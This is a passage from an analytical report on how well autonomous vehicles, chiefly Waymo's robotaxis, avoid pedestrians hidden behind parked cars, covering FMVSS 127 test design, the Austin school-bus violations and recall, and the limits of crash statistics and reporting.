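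In both tests, the tester sets the speed at which the car reaches the parked vehicles, and a run counts only if the car arrives at that speed. The tests therefore score how well a car brakes from a given speed, not whether it slows down by itself on the approach.

The dummy's walking pace also matters a great deal. If the parked vehicles are 1 metre to the side of a car that is 1.8 metres wide, the dummy must cover 1.9 metres to reach the middle of the car's front, which takes 1.37 seconds. With a half-second delay before braking and a deceleration of 8 m/s², the car can stop in time from 50 km/h, the top speed in the US test. A child running at 10 km/h would cover the same distance in half the time, and the car could stop in time only from about 11 km/h. A car travelling at 30 km/h would hit the child at 24 km/h. So a car could pass the US test at every speed and still be a serious danger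 to a running child on a residential street.

FMVSS 127 also tests for needless braking, somewhat like a paired control. The car drives at 80 km/h between two parked vehicles with nobody there, and the system must not add more than 0.25 g of braking (about 2.5 m/s²). This limit allows gentle precautionary slowing, such as the 2 m/s² that Luo and colleagues' rule-based teacher applies before a parked vehicle, but a car gets no credit for it under the standard.

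A test of anticipation would have to let the car choose its approach speed, use the same street with and without a hidden child, and measure both the impact and the time lost. Luo and colleagues' parking-lot trials came close to this, since the planner chose its own speed and ran both with and without a dummy, but each version had only five trials of each kind.

### Stopping for school buses

In one case, traffic law does require caution before a pedestrian is visible. Every US state requires drivers to stop for a school bus that is letting children on or off, partly because the bus hides children who cross in front of it. Drivers must stop even if they see no child, and they don't need to estimate how likely one is to be there.

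Waymo's cars have repeatedly passed school buses illegally. By December 2025, the school district in Austin, Texas, had reported 19 cases since the start of the school year, at least five of them after Waymo updated its software on 17 November, according to TechCrunch's *Feds ask Waymo about robotaxis repeatedly passing school buses in Austin*. Riggs, who looked into the cases, told KQED that the cars weren't entirely at fault in all of them. Waymo issued a recall in December 2025 to correct the software.

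On 9 November 2026, NHTSA opened a review of whether that recall had worked. It covers 2,895 vehicles (Reuters, *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, 2026). The defect could make a car pass a bus with flashing red lights or an extended stop arm after first slowing or stopping for it. Most of the incidents happened after November 2025, when Waymo said every affected car had the corrected software.

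This review is separate from the Santa Monica investigation and concerns a different kind of failure. Going by the published figures, no rule required the car on 24th Street to go slower than it did. The bus cases involved an explicit rule, a large and easily recognised vehicle, and often a correct first response by the car. In principle, a hand-written rule handles these cases better than almost any others involving hidden pedestrians, but it works only if the car detects that the rule still applies.

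### Injury rates on the road

Waymo reports 95% fewer crashes that cause serious injury than human drivers, according to *The 5 Most Concerning Incidents Involving Waymo Vehicles* (Hawkins, 2026). That figure covers everyone, including people in cars. For pedestrians, Waymo told TechCrunch in December 2025 that it had twelve times fewer injury crashes than human drivers, a reduction of about 92%.

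How much of that reduction applies to hidden pedestrians depends on how common such crashes are among human drivers. Suppose that over the same distance human drivers have 100 pedestrian injury crashes and Waymo's cars have 8. In the German data of Brockmann and Unger, an obstructed view played a part in about 15% of serious crossing crashes. If that share applied here, human drivers would have 15 crashes with hidden pedestrians. Waymo has only 8 pedestrian crashes of any kind, so it would have cut the hidden ones by at least 47%. But with the 6% that British police record for parked vehicles, human drivers would have 6 such crashes and Waymo could also have 6, in which case the whole improvement would come from pedestrians in plain view.

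Neither share fits the comparison exactly, since both come from other countries and cover only crashes with deaths or serious injuries. Still, a large drop in pedestrian injuries could occur with a large drop in collisions with hidden pedestrians, a small drop or none.

US companies must report crashes of automated vehicles to NHTSA. Waymo's entry for the Santa Monica collision, NHTSA's *Report 30270-13850* (2026), has fields for injury, weather, road type and the car's movement, but only the written description mentions that the girl came from behind an SUV. The entry also lists the car's speed as 6 mph, which was its speed at impact, although it had approached at 17 mph. A researcher who sorted reports by speed would wrongly conclude that the car had approached very slowly.

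Differences in reporting also bias the comparison against Waymo. The company has to report any contact with a pedestrian, but a human driver who knocks a child over at 6 mph may never appear in police records if the child gets up and walks away. A raw count of minor injuries would therefore make human drivers look safer than they are. Counting only serious injuries reduces this problem, but it excludes collisions like the one in Santa Monica and leaves very few cases.

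The numbers for children are smaller still. KQED found in federal records that the Santa Monica crash was only the second recorded contact between a Waymo and a child. The same article describes a November 2025 incident in Scottsdale, Arizona, in which a car stopped on the foot of a teenager who was getting out of it. Two cases are too few to estimate a rate, let alone a separate rate for hidden children. A better measure would count how often the cars pass places where a child could be hidden, how fast they pass them, and how much distance they have left when someone appears. Waymo's logs should contain all three, including for the many times when nobody was hurt.
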